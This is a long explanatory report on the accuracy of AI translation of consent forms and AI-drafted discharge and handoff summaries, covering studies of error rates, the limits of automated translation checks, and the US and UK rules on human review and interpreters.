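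A hospital can apply the results for discharge instructions to consent forms only with caution, because the two documents contain different kinds of information. Discharge instructions are mostly directions for the patient. A consent form must also state how likely each harm is, and if a translation changes Mrs. Tran's risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it reads just as smoothly as a correct one. Words such as "rare" and "common" are worse, since they may suggest a different frequency in another language. Consent forms also include many conditions, such as that the doctor may operate if the bowel tears, or may leave part of the polyp if removing it looks unsafe. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) warns that AI translation can make cautious or conditional advice sound definite. If the translated form says the doctor "will" operate,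 it describes a different procedure from the one Mrs. Tran discussed.

Negation matters in both consent and discharge documents, but consent forms also use it to state the patient's rights, for example that refusing will not affect her other care. They also contain legal terms that may have no close Vietnamese equivalent.

The error scales may not carry over to consent documents either. Martos and colleagues graded errors by their expected effect on clinical care. If a translation omits a rare complication that never happens, the patient's care is unchanged, and a grader could reasonably call the error harmless. But the patient still agreed to the procedure without knowing one of its risks.

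### Plainer consent forms

AI can also rewrite a form in simpler words before anyone translates it. *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* describes an early attempt in April 2023. Researchers instructed GPT-4 to rewrite each form at the average American reading level while keeping its content and meaning. Three medical authors and a malpractice defense attorney then compared the old and new versions. According to an October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, the forms came from 15 academic medical centers, and their median reading level fell from grade 13.9 (college level) to 8.9.

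*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* reports less reassuring results from Korea. ChatGPT-4o simplified liver surgery consent forms from seven institutions, and seven liver surgery specialists judged the content. The simplified forms were easier to read by both Korean readability measures, but the specialists rated their descriptions of risk and their overall quality lower than those of the originals. Sentences about risk are often long because they contain qualifications, so shortening them can easily remove a condition or a number.

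The October 2026 review found no study showing that patients understood more or made better decisions after AI simplified a form. Simplifying a form before translating it may still help the translation, since Hibbs and colleagues advise writers to avoid idioms and complex sentences in text that readers may put through translation software.

### Spoken interpreting

Live speech has been studied less than written text, and the results are mostly worse. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of doctors' speech from real clinic visits, including the pauses and restarts. In early 2026 a researcher read the passages to the Google Translate app for translation into six languages, and trained interpreters worked from the recordings. Professional translators turned the results back into English, and a clinician who did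 not know which came from the app judged which errors were clinically important. The app made such errors in 33% of cases and the interpreters in 5%. The app's rate was 14% for Spanish and Vietnamese, and 43% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili together. In one case, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." The translation back into English may have introduced some of the errors, but that would have affected both the app's results and the interpreters'.

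Those passages were all translated from English into the patient's language. Consent also depends on accurate translation into English of Mrs. Tran's questions, her history and her answer when the doctor asks her to repeat the plan. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a systematic review in which error rates were higher for translation into English, and Lopez Vera adds that accuracy falls most for non-European languages. Lopez Vera imagines a patient whose idiom for pressure in the chest is translated as "discomfort", so the doctor sees no reason to investigate. A patient who doesn't understand the English translation can't correct it.

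The size of this weakness now probably depends on the system. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* used 20 real consultations recorded between December 2024 and November 2025. Professional medical interpreters gave ChatGPT's translations a median accuracy score of 5 on a six-point scale and Google Translate's a median of 2. A hospital therefore should not judge language models by tests of Google Translate, or vice versa.

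Interpreters' spoken errors can also end up in clinical notes written by ambient AI scribes, as *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found in simulated English and Spanish visits.

### How one small error changes a decision

Suppose the English line on Mrs. Tran's form says to take her blood thinner until Sunday evening, then stop until the doctor says to restart. With one added negative, the Vietnamese version would say not to take the drug until Sunday evening. She would stop as soon as she read it, losing the drug's protection against stroke for the rest of the week, and start again on Sunday, when she should be stopping.

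She arrives on Wednesday with the drug in her blood, believing she followed the instructions. If a nurse asks through an interpreter when she took her last tablet, the doctor will probably postpone the procedure. But if the nurse asks only whether she followed the instructions, she will say yes, and the doctor may remove a large polyp from a patient whose blood does not clot normally.

A wrong weekday can do similar damage. Vietnamese names Monday to Saturday by number, so Monday is the "second day" and Tuesday the "third". If the form says "no tablets from Monday" and the translation says Tuesday, Mrs. Tran takes the drug for an extra day. Both faulty sentences are grammatical and plausible, so she has no reason to question them.

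### Software checks on a translation

A clinic with a patient waiting may want to use software to check a translation before, or instead of, the human review that US rules require for critical documents. Three methods of automated checking are common, and each can miss errors like these.

In **back-translation**, software translates the English into Vietnamese, then translates the Vietnamese back into English without seeing the original, and someone compares the two English versions. The method needs no Vietnamese reader, and it would expose the wrong weekday, because "Tuesday" would come back where the doctor had written "Monday". But it can also hide a mistake. Suppose the gastroenterologist types "Hold your blood thinner from Monday", using "hold" as clinicians do, to mean "stop for now". If the software picks a Vietnamese verb that means "keep", it may well translate that verb back as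 "hold". The doctor sees his own sentence and approves it, while Mrs. Tran reads that she should keep her blood thinner from Monday. Translating back into English can also introduce errors that cast doubt on a sound translation.

**Similarity scores** compare the machine's text with a trusted translation. The best known is BLEU, which counts matching runs of words. Its usual form is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

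where p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's text that also occur in the trusted one, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on up to four. B is a penalty for being too short. It equals e^(1 − r/c) when the machine's text has c words and the trusted text has a larger number, r.

A text can score well even when it reverses an instruction, as an example in English shows. The trusted text is "Do not take your tablet after Sunday evening" (eight words), and the machine's text is "Take your tablet after Sunday evening" (six words). Every run of words in the machine's text also occurs in the trusted one, so all four shares equal 1. The only deduction is for length, which gives a score of e^(1 − 8/6), or about 0.72. That is higher than any tool scored in Arabic or Chinese in the Monash pilot. "Stop taking the pills once Sunday evening is over" is correct but scores zero, because it shares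 no run of three words with the trusted text.

Newer scores compare meaning instead of words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and the score measures how close the two lists are. This method works across languages and produced the 0.95 averages for late-2025 models. It correctly treats "pills" and "tablets" as nearly the same, but one missing "not" in a leaflet of several hundred words barely changes the score. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may miss an invented dose or a "take" that should be "do not take".

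**Quality estimation** scores a translation without a trusted one to compare it with, so a clinic could use it on a new document. A model learns from many translations that people have scored, then predicts a score for a new translation and its source text. The model learns what people generally consider a good translation, so it may give a high score to a sentence with one fatally wrong word.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared quality estimation with back-translation. They chose 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions, favoring ones likely to be mistranslated, and ran them through Google Translate into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged nine of the translations to carry at least a moderate clinical risk. The quality estimation model, COMET-QE, rated two of those nine as consistent with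 the source and five as keeping most of its meaning, and placed only two in its lowest category.

The researchers then asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give each translation to a patient. Thirty saw the quality rating and 35 saw a back-translation. The bilingual physicians had rated the translation of one sentence, which gave doses for two antibiotics, as high risk. Among the physicians who saw a back-translation, 94% rejected it, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality rating. The bilingual physicians called the translation of another sentence, about epilepsy drugs, life-threatening, but a fifth of the physicians who saw the quality rating would have given it to a patient.

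Across all 28 sentences, the quality rating significantly improved the physicians' decisions, weighted by their confidence, but back-translation did not. Back-translation helped more than the rating when the translation was bad, and less when it was sound. On a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, only 31% of the physicians with a back-translation decided correctly, and 23% of those with the rating. Mrs. Tran needs this warning because she takes a blood thinner, and those drugs add to her risk of bleeding.

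COMET-QE has newer versions, and hospitals can now also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) tried both, along with similarity scores, on German radiology reports that DeepL had translated into English in January 2026. Eight radiologists rated most of the translations good or excellent, but they also found that DeepL had translated a German term for increased hardening of tissue as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

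All eight radiologists read the same 30 reports, and 18 of the translations were rated poor or unusable by at least one of them. No automated method could reliably tell those 18 from the rest. Given one report that needed review and one that did not, the methods ranked the first higher 51% to 65% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers counted a report as needing review only if at least two radiologists had rated it poor or unusable, which left eight reports, the two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, reached 79% and 77%. The similarity scores stayed near 50%.

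Part of the explanation is that the radiologists' ratings of the same report agreed only slightly better than chance, which gave the software an unreliable target. They agreed much more on which words to change, so Seibold and colleagues trained a model to predict which passages a radiologist would correct. When the model compared a passage that at least six of the eight radiologists had edited with one that fewer had edited, it ranked the first higher 73% of the time. Highlighting the passages most likely to need correction could show a translator where to start reading, but a translator who read only those passages would still miss many of the errors.

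## What must happen before an AI-translated consent document reaches a patient?

In the United States, a qualified human translator must review a machine-translated consent form, and the hospital must separately offer a qualified interpreter for the conversation about it. Both duties come from regulations under Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination in health care, including by national origin, which can cover language. It applies to virtually every organization in the US health system, according to *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025). The Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it.

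### Three triggers for human review

The rule on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), is a single sentence. It appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online edition of the regulation. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
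- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Any one of the three triggers is enough, and Mrs. Tran's consent form meets them all. The form concerns her right to refuse the procedure, so it is critical to her rights. Accuracy is essential because a wrong date for her last tablet could cause a bleed or a stroke. The form also describes the procedure and its complications in technical terms, and it includes a non-literal phrase, "hold your blood thinner", that software can translate as its opposite. If the clinic first rewrote the form in plain English, it might no longer meet the third trigger, but the first two would still apply.

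While writing the 2024 rule, the Office for Civil Rights declined a commenter's request to require human review of every machine translation and chose not to make hospitals tell patients when they use machine translation, according to the National Law Review. A hospital can therefore machine-translate its visiting hours and post the result without human review. The exemption is narrow in practice, since many health care documents will probably meet at least one of the triggers for human review.

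Hospitals must take "reasonable steps" to give patients meaningful access, but the rule doesn't require them to translate every consent form, and the review requirement applies only if they choose machine translation. A clinic that can't find a Vietnamese translator might give Mrs. Tran the English form and have an interpreter read it aloud, as the Fresno hospital's policy allowed. She would then go home with nothing written in Vietnamese about Sunday's tablet. For languages with few translators, a strict review rule may leave some patients with less written information in their own language, even if it prevents dangerous errors.

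### Who counts as qualified

Section 92.4 of the regulations defines qualified bilingual staff as well as translators and interpreters.

| Role | Work | Skill the person must have demonstrated | Mrs. Tran's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified translator | Translates documents and reviews machine translations | Proficiency in written English and another written language | Checks the Vietnamese form against the English |
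| Qualified interpreter | Interprets between people who do not share a language | Proficiency in both spoken languages | Relays her questions and the doctor's answers |
| Qualified bilingual staff | Speak to patients directly, as an assigned part of their job | Proficiency in both spoken languages, including medical vocabulary | A Vietnamese-speaking doctor explains the procedure without an interpreter |

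A translator must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, using the necessary specialist terms, without changing, omitting or adding anything. The translator must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The HHS Office for Civil Rights quotes these requirements in its December 5, 2024 letter to health organizations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*.

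A bilingual clinician may not meet these requirements. A doctor who grew up speaking Vietnamese at home may talk easily with Mrs. Tran but never have learned to write about bowel surgery in Vietnamese. The Fresno nurse who was tested only in spoken Spanish would have had the same problem. The HHS Office for Civil Rights warns that employees' own descriptions of their proficiency are not sufficient evidence. The reviewer must also be impartial, so even a doctor who writes excellent Vietnamese may be a poor choice to check the form for a procedure he recommended.

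The definition of a qualified translator includes no exam or certificate. One hospital might require national certification while another uses its own short test, and both could call their reviewers qualified. If the Office investigated, each hospital would have to show that its reviewer had the necessary skills.

### Emergencies, later review and warnings

The regulation sets no deadline for the review, but the 2024 letter treats review after use as an exception for emergencies. The Office gives the example of an ambulance technician who must treat a patient urgently and has no other language help. The technician may reasonably use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable afterwards.

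This might cover a nurse who uses a translation app to ask Mrs. Tran about her head injury just after she arrives at the emergency department. It would not cover the consent form for her polyp removal, because the clinic planned that procedure in advance and had time to arrange a review. The letter contains no exception for ordinary staffing problems, such as a full waiting room or a translator's day off. A later check also does much less good for a consent form than for a conversation in an ambulance, because the doctor may have removed the polyp by the time a translator finds that the form omitted a risk.

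When a document does not need a translator's review, the Office wants hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The wording of this passage is careless, because it describes exempt documents as those that are not critical, do not need to be accurate, "or" do not contain complex language. Read literally, this would exempt a consent form merely because it is written in short, simple sentences. Under the regulation, a translator must review any text that is critical, needs to be accurate or contains complex language, so a document is exempt only if none of the three applies. A hospital should follow the regulation where the passage differs from it.

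The letter also has less legal force than the regulation. According to a footnote, it does not bind the public and only describes how HHS understands the rules. The regulation itself requires a translator to review a consent form, but the warning to patients is guidance, issued by the same Office that had left a notice requirement out of the rule seven months earlier.

### Changes in federal law since 2025

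The machine translation rule was still in force on July 20, 2026, with the same three triggers. A federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only those that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS announced on June 1, 2026, that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination.

A later change matters more for language access. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bans national-origin discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations used to prohibit practices with a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended one. A hospital that gave everyone the same English form could have violated that rule, since the form harms only people who can't read it. On July 23, 2026, HHS ended this kind of liability and limited Title VI enforcement to intentional discrimination,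 although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of aging services, notes that the changes apply only to Title VI. Section 1557's specific duties therefore remain, and a clinic that gives Mrs. Tran an unreviewed machine translation breaks the rule whatever its intentions. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital facing enforcement might now argue that the translation rule goes further than the statute allows. A court's response is hard to predict.

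In March 2025 President Trump signed an order making English the official language of the United States. According to Family Voices, an organization for families of children with special health care needs, the Justice Department then issued a memorandum directing federal agencies to use AI and machine translation to reduce the cost of manual translation. Neither document changes what hospitals owe their patients. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) explains that the order does not by itself alter services at federally funded organizations, and the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* makes the same point about the memorandum.

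There is less evidence about enforcement. In September 2026 the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department. The Office is evidently still pursuing communication failures, but that case concerned disability and does not show how strictly the Office would apply the translation rule.

### The conversation and the Medicare conditions

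Even if the Vietnamese form is perfect, section 92.201(c)(1) requires the clinic to offer Mrs. Tran a qualified interpreter, free of charge, whenever she needs interpretation. The interpreter may work by phone or video if the connection is clear and free of lags. Mrs. Tran may decline the offer, but the clinic may not require her to bring her own interpreter.

Her adult son can interpret the consent discussion only if she asks for him herself, in private, with a qualified interpreter present and her son out of the room. He must also agree, the clinic must document her request and his agreement, and relying on him must be appropriate in the circumstances. Asking in private lets her say if she would rather her son did not hear about her bowel. Otherwise, an unqualified adult may interpret only temporarily, in an emergency that threatens someone's safety, and a qualified interpreter must later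 confirm or supplement what was said.

Speech translation software does not meet the duty to offer an interpreter, because the regulatory criteria for interpreters, such as following interpreter ethics, describe a person. The National Law Review finds the rules ambiguous about AI but concludes that AI cannot in practice replace a qualified human where patients need meaningful language access.

In its 2024 letter, the Office for Civil Rights wrote that the interpreter must convey a proposed treatment so that the patient "fully understands" the consequences of accepting or refusing it. This is hard to do because the interpreter is not allowed to add to or change the doctor's words, so a faithful interpretation of a confusing explanation will also be confusing.

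Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most Americans aged 65 and over, must also meet its conditions. Under 42 CFR 482.13, patients have the right to make informed decisions about their care. The record must also contain properly executed consent forms for procedures where the medical staff or the law requires written consent, and the form must be in the chart before an operation, except in emergencies. Medicare's guidance to inspectors lists what a proper form includes, such as the name of the procedure, a statement that someone explained its benefits, material risks and alternatives, and a dated signature.

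Inspectors can apply these conditions to machine translations, even though the conditions do not mention them, as they applied the patient-rights condition to English forms in Fresno. Unlike the complaint process under Section 1557, inspections do not depend on a patient realizing that something went wrong, because inspectors open charts themselves. However, inspectors are less likely to catch a bad translation than a missing one, because an English-speaking inspector can see that a Vietnamese speaker signed an English form but cannot tell that a Vietnamese form has the wrong weekday.

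### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

States have mostly regulated AI in patient communications by requiring disclosure to patients that software produced a text. Review, in which a person checks the text for errors, is a separate safeguard. Disclosure alone would do little for Mrs. Tran, who might read the form more warily but has no English version she can use to check the date.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that AI generated it. The law does not require human review, but it waives both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

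The exemption is poorly suited to translation because it requires the reviewer to be licensed to provide care but doesn't mention language skills. The federal rule requires language skills and no clinical license, so a doctor's review might remove the need for the disclaimer without satisfying that rule. Most translators are not licensed health care providers, so a clinic that used a qualified translator would satisfy the federal rule but might still need the disclaimer. It is also unclear whether AI "generates" a message when it translates a form that a doctor wrote. A cautious clinic would include the disclaimer and have a qualified translator review the form.

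Another California bill, AB 1242, was stricter about translation. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1242*, excluded machine output from the definition of "translation" unless a qualified translator "reviews and appropriately revises" it before it reaches its audience. This is clearer than the federal rule, which does not mention revision or say when the review must happen. However, the bill's definitions would have applied to the language plans of the state's health and human services departments, not to hospitals in general.

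The bill failed. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it in committee on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242*, and the two-year session ended on August 31. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) does not list it among the five main health care AI bills that reached the governor. Supporters would have to introduce a new bill in the next session.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients or their representatives if they use AI in relation to a health care service or treatment. They must do so by the date of the first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This wording is broad enough that it probably covers AI-translated consent forms. A second Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose this and review the records it creates,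 but translating a form is not diagnosis. Neither law requires a reviewer who can read Vietnamese. Hospitals in both states must still follow the federal rule, so adding a disclaimer to an unreviewed consent form does not make it lawful.

### The United Kingdom

UK law has no counterpart to the American rule on machine translation and starts instead from what the patient needs to know. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. The court added that doctors do not meet this duty by overwhelming a patient with technical information or by obtaining a signature.

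For a UK patient in Mrs. Tran's position, the doctor would meet that duty by taking reasonable care to make her aware of the risk of bleeding. An unreviewed translation would not in itself breach the duty, since a good conversation through an interpreter could make up for a defective form. Even a flawless form would not be enough if she didn't follow the conversation.

NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care deals with language more directly. It advises services to provide professional interpreters and discourages the use of relatives. It also advises against automated online translation, on the grounds that nobody can assure its quality. This is stricter than the American rule, which permits machine translation with review, but it is guidance for commissioners of services, so breaking it does not have the same legal consequences. It also predates large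 language models and contains little about what a human reviewer of their translations should do.

### What the rules leave open

The American rule has the same gap, since it requires review by a qualified translator but does not specify how to do the review. A translator could compare every sentence of the Vietnamese form with the English, or read only the Vietnamese and correct whatever sounds odd. The second method is quicker but would miss a wrong weekday. The rule also does not specify whether a translator may read only the passages that software has flagged, or how much text one person can reasonably check in an hour.

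Other parts of the regulation give hospitals some reason to review properly. Language services must be "accurate and timely", so a careless review that leaves a dangerous error may still breach the rule. But accuracy and timeliness conflict when a patient is waiting, because a full comparison takes longer and a translation is of little use to Mrs. Tran if it arrives after she has gone home.

It is also unclear how long a review remains valid. The clinic can reasonably reuse approved standard wording until the English changes. But if the doctor moves the date of Mrs. Tran's last tablet from Sunday to Monday and the software translates the line again, the new Vietnamese sentence is an unreviewed machine translation. Under the three triggers, a translator has to review it, however small the edit.

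The machine translation rule does not require the translator to sign anything or the hospital to keep the unedited draft. When the Office for Civil Rights investigates a complaint, it gives substantial weight to the importance of the communication and can also consider how well the hospital's written language procedures work. A hospital with a sound procedure but no record of the review may struggle to show that anyone followed it. Dynamic Language, which sells translation services, claims that most organizations cannot tell from their records which translations a human reviewed. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible given how often hospitals fail to document their use of interpreters.

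The voluntary standard ASTM F2575-23 recommends labeling each text as either a "bilingually reviewed translation" or an "unedited machine translation", according to *MW Section 1557 Checklist 2025* (2025), a guide from the language company MasterWord. A label would let a nurse see that no translator had reviewed Mrs. Tran's form yet. It would not show who the translator was, or whether that person compared the translation with the English source. To document this, the clinic would need to keep the English source, the machine's draft and the corrected version, along with the reviewer's name and qualifications and the date of the review. An investigator with a Vietnamese translator could then check whether the review had caught the errors in the draft.

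## What errors do AI-written handoff and discharge summaries contain?

AI-written summaries leave things out more often than they make things up, according to most studies that counted both. In a Stanford pilot in 2025, physicians reported omissions in 25% of the drafts they rated and hallucinations in 2%. In a comparison published in November 2026, reviewers found fewer omissions in AI summaries than in doctors' own. Published error rates range from under 2% to nearly 50%, partly because researchers count different things.

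### How software builds a summary

Software first selects the records it will read. In the pilot, Stanford's MedAgentBrief used physicians' notes from the admission. An Epic tool at NYU Langone Health in New York used only notes longer than 500 characters (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). Neither tool would have read a nurse's one-line entry about Mrs. Tran's blood thinner.

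The simplest way to draft a summary with a language model is to put all the notes into one prompt. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MedAgentBrief, that works in stages instead. A language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then reads the other progress notes in date order, adds whatever seems important and tags each new statement with the note it came from. A final pass checks for statements that the notes do not support, and the tags become links to the source notes.

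Grolleau and colleagues compared single-prompt and staged summaries of 30 Stanford admissions. Senior physicians chose three facts per admission that a good summary must not omit, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment, and a panel of ten language models checked whether each summary included them. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, single-prompt summaries included 48% of these facts and staged summaries included 65%, so even the staged method omitted about a third. Stronger models did better. The physicians took the facts from the original human-written summaries, so the test can't show whether a doctor would have included more.

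Most omissions probably arise when the model selects the important information. The final pass restores few of them because it starts from statements already in the draft.

Links to the notes are also limited, because a summary can misrepresent events even when each detail comes from the chart. One test summary said a patient was starting apixaban, a blood thinner, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another, fondaparinux. A similar mistake about Mrs. Tran could lead a ward doctor to think she started her blood thinner after the fall, although she was already taking it when she hit her head.

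Repeated summarizing adds errors. The models in NYU's tool couldn't take in a whole chart at once, so one model summarized each note, and another merged the results into daily summaries and then into lists of day-to-day changes. The final draft relied largely on those lists. Small and colleagues found that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need to summarize charts in stages.

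Models can also invent a reason for a real event. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening had not yet been done.

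Software for nursing handoffs often drafts each section separately. At three Taiwanese hospitals, the nurse selects a patient, and the system retrieves the data and sends the model a different prompt for each section. The nurse then revises the compiled draft (*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*). Using separate prompts makes it harder for the draft to skip a whole topic, but it may still omit a fact that fits none of them.

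### The Stanford pilot

From August 1 to October 11, 2025, MedAgentBrief used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a new summary every night for each patient on a 24-bed unit. The unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could ignore them. The tool produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of their discharge summaries, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

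In feedback on 100 drafts, physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. Inaccuracies and hallucinations overlap, because a wrong statement about a patient usually has no support in the chart. Under the broader definition of hallucination used earlier, the rate would probably be closer to 20% than 2%.

In most of the omissions, the draft left out the plan for a stable long-term condition, did not convey doubt about the diagnosis, or mentioned a detail without enough emphasis. The first kind is worrying for Mrs. Tran because her irregular heartbeat is a stable long-term condition, and her treatment for it makes the fall dangerous.

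The physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the drafts. They thought 11 could cause mild harm, though they considered this unlikely in most cases. They thought one could cause moderate harm. That draft correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The next doctor might have assumed the tablets were the end of the original course and stopped them. Two independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

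These results are encouraging, but they probably understate the errors. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and on only 12 of the 165 they did not use, so the error rates mainly describe drafts that physicians found good enough to use. The researchers also wrote that physicians could identify the omissions during review, but the researchers knew only of omissions that physicians reported, so they could not have counted any that physicians missed.

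Stanford kept using the tool for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from its record-system supplier. The pilot's error rates may not apply to that product, which may select different notes and use a different model and prompt.

### Handoff and chart summaries

The New York emergency clinicians who assessed 50 GPT-4 handoff summaries in early 2024 raised safety concerns about three of them (6%). They noted six omissions of medications, laboratory results or other essential details, in addition to the eight disagreements described earlier. Their median rating was 4 out of 5 for both quality and usefulness (*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff*). They had treated the patients, so they were well placed to notice mistakes, but the study did not include the ward doctors taking over, who might have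 wanted different information.

A larger emergency study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), found many more errors in GPT-4 summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors, while 47% omitted clinically relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. But inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the section on the patient's plan, which the next team uses to decide what to do.

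At UC San Diego Health, ten physicians tried Epic's chart summaries and commented on 147 of them. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information and five about hallucinations. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was recorded in a note the tool had processed. In another case, a physician commented that the summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when a cardiologist had called it "severe".

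These counts include only what physicians chose to write about, so the true number of errors could be higher. Another 27 comments were about the limit on how much text the tool could read.

### Errors in the notes that summaries draw on

A summary can also repeat an error already in the notes, many of which are now written by ambient scribes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations came from recorded UK appointments with actors as patients, US clinic visits and scenarios that the researchers wrote. Language models proposed possible errors, two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements.

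By this method, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified error, or 24.8% excluding invented identity details and dates. The lower figure may be closer to the rate in hospitals, because the scribes in the study had no patient record, and a hospital's system could have supplied the patient's name and sex.

The lead author works at Composo, a company that sells software for evaluating AI output and would benefit if buyers worried more about scribe errors. The researchers published all their findings and prompts, so others can check them. A clinician who took no part in the study confirmed all 12 verified errors in a sample and also accepted four proposed errors that the models had rejected. This suggests that the count was strict, though clinicians may also tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

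The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. One scribe recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor specified. Another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

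Some notes described things that had not happened. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone calls, and one note listed a heart tracing as done when the clinic still had to arrange it. These errors are especially dangerous in a handoff. If Mrs. Tran's note records a repeat head scan as done when the doctor has only planned it, the night team will not order it.

Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has collected similar cases from the NHS. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient who was wrongly told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because an AI scribe had dropped the word "null" from the result. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed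 nor discussed. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

The English health service uses 27 different AI scribes, and a collection of cases cannot show how often any of them makes mistakes. The cases do show patients finding errors, and according to Healthwatch England, mistakes may stay in the record if the patient does not notice them. Mrs. Tran could not check a letter written in English, so she would not have that protection.

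### Do doctors write better summaries?

More than 15 years of research has shown that human-written discharge summaries are often incomplete or late, or fail to give a workable plan (*Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*). A doctor may also have to summarize a long stay by a patient they have known only briefly. One Stanford physician said she had not been fully aware of a patient's anemia until she read an AI draft.

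The comparison most favorable to AI is a study from Stony Brook University in New York, published in *Digital Medicine* (Gasparino, 2026, *SBU Study*). Hospital doctors and primary care physicians compared AI and human summaries of 60 internal medicine stays lasting 7 to 21 days. They preferred the AI version for 95% of the stays, rated it higher for accuracy and completeness, and found fewer omissions in it (UA.News, *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*). Both kinds contained errors, and the likely harm from those errors did not differ significantly.

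Software is probably well suited to summarizing long stays, because fatigue doesn't affect how it processes three weeks of notes. An earlier Stony Brook study of GPT-4o, *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models* (2024), found AI summaries only comparable to human ones in factual accuracy and completeness, but better in overall quality.

Reviewers' preference is also a poor measure of safety. They may like clear, tidy writing, and they can often recognize when AI wrote it. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, general practitioners who had not been told who the author was guessed correctly about 90% of the time.

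Other comparisons were less favorable:

- **A Dutch academic hospital, 292 pairs.** Eight clinicians who did not know the author rated the AI summaries as equally correct and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones (*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*).
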